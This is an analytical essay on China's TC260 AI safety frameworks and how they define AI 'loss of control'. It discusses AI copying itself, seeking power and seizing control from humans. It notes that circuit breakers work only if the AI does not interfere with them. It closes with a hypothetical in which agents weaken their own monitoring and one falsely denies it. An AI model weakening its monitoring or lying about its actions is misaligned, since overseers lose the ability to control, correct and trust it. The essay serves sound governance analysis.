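TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people apply it. It lists among the ethical risks of applying AI that AI may in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans".

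The framework's remedies are much weaker than this warning. It lists two technical measures against ethical risks. Developers should filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have emergency controls. Only the emergency controls are relevant to an AI that tries to take power, and an AI able to do so might get around them. Developers should also use "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", but the framework does not explain how to tell whether an algorithm is effective or reliable.

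The documents cover human intervention much better. TC260 recommends that organisations in key sectors keep AI under human authorisation and control, record cases where staff reject its decisions, and investigate why they disagreed. These organisations should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident, and developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. TC260 also wants to register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, a rare attempt to single out AI by how powerful it is.

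TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asks developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training sets, remove functions that people might abuse, and trace how their systems are used. It also covers automated cyberattacks, faked identities and "cognitive warfare", including interference in other countries' affairs. It still does not cover misuse by the state, and it mentions government staff as people who might carelessly enter work secrets into a chatbot.

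#### Framework 2.0

A year later TC260 turned the warning into a principle in Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, which calls for trustworthy applications and for preventing loss of control. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap". In Wang's view, the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the principle guards against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. In its preface, TC260 says it updated the framework because AI had advanced "beyond expectation", with new reasoning models and powerful models that anyone could download.

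The measures are also more concrete. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for a system that leaves the final decision to people at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also asks developers to test regularly for signs that a model might get out of control. This is a clear advance on 2019, though a circuit breaker is mainly a way to intervene and works only if the AI does not interfere with it.

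Version 1.0 already covered misuse of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and gave the advice about training data, although Sheehan and Singer describe this misuse as part of what the second version added. The second version expanded the discussion by explaining how models pick up such knowledge in training and how search tools add to it. The warnings about downloadable models were newer. TC260 thinks these models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it recommends only assessing the flaws that spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it does little about criminals who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

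None of this shows that loss of control became a high priority. The framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer note that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. According to a later issue of AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to the newsletter, China's official white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other weapons of mass destruction that AI might help people make.

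The frameworks also use "loss of control" in three different senses. In version 1.0, it refers to a failure of reliability, and appears beside reduced performance and interruptions as something that improper use or an outside attack can cause in a self-driving car or a diagnostic system. In version 2.0, it refers to abuse, specifically loss of control over knowledge of weapons, with terrorists as the danger. In the new principle, it refers to containment. A company told to "prevent loss of control" would have to check which sense was meant.

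### A definition that Tsinghua overlooked

In December 2025, Li Qiang, who heads a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, tried to define "loss of control" in an entry for Tsinghua CISS's glossary of AI risk terms. Tsinghua CISS posted the entry on 20 January 2026. According to the English text, there is "no established definition" of the term. The claim is stronger in the Chinese text, which states that no definition yet exists in Chinese writing on AI.

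The practice guide had defined loss-of-control risk almost five years earlier, and CCID had published very similar wording in April 2025. The Chinese sentence therefore seems to be wrong, unless one insists on distinguishing the risk of losing control from the loss itself. The English sentence is fair, because a definition that specialists overlook is hardly established. Li quotes Framework 2.0 at length but not the guide, though both came from TC260, and this omission is some evidence, though not much, that the guide had little influence on later thinking.

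Li defines an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This improves on the guide's definition in two ways. It makes clear that either failure is enough, which the guide leaves open. It also drops the condition that people understand the system, so a neural network that works as intended and stops on command would be under control even if nobody could explain its results.

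The first alternative has the drawback of covering almost any fault. If the company's agent installs the wrong update, the company has lost control of it under this definition because the agent failed to do what people intended, even if an administrator reverses the update a minute later. Neither definition mentions an AI's own aims. Li starts from Framework 2.0's passage on self-awareness, but the result omits most of what is distinctive about that passage.

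Li's suggestion to borrow two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group is more promising. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered a particular act. Applied to AI, the tests would separate a developer's general control over a system from its responsibility for a particular action the system took.

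### Would the guide cover agents that weaken their own monitoring?

A hypothetical case is a good test of the guide's class. Suppose an AI developer monitors the agents its own staff use, and two of the agents take routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. One then falsely denies doing so. The developer suspects the agents were simply too determined to finish their tasks, but cannot work out why they acted as they did.

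The agents' behaviour probably goes beyond what the developer foresaw. A company that monitors its agents must expect some of them to misbehave, but it would hardly expect routine instructions to have this effect. The behaviour also goes beyond what the developer understands, but it is less certain that it goes beyond what the developer can control. The developer found out, so it has not lost all oversight, but the agents have weakened its monitoring, which is one of the main ways to keep control of an agent.

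The guide's class covers the case if any one of the three conditions is enough, but this is uncertain if all three are required. The class includes risks as well as damage already done, so the guide's focus on ethical harm does not necessarily exclude an incident inside a company's own systems. A false denial also makes it harder to establish who or what was responsible, which is one of the harms TC260 had in mind.

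TC260's other wordings fit the case less well. Its 2019 definition of controllability would not cover it, because nobody is abusing the agents. The passage in Framework 1.0 about AI seizing control might not cover it either, since the agents have not sought power or copied themselves, as far as the developer knows. The practice guide's class does not depend on motive, so it applies whether the agents were overeager or had a worse aim. By the tests Li borrowed, the developer has overall control of its agents but not effective control of these acts, which it did not order.

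The guide would put agents that weaken their own monitoring in the same class as a medical program whose results slowly drift. It does not grade risks to show that an AI that interferes with its supervision needs a faster response, so the developer would have to decide for itself whether to stop the agents.
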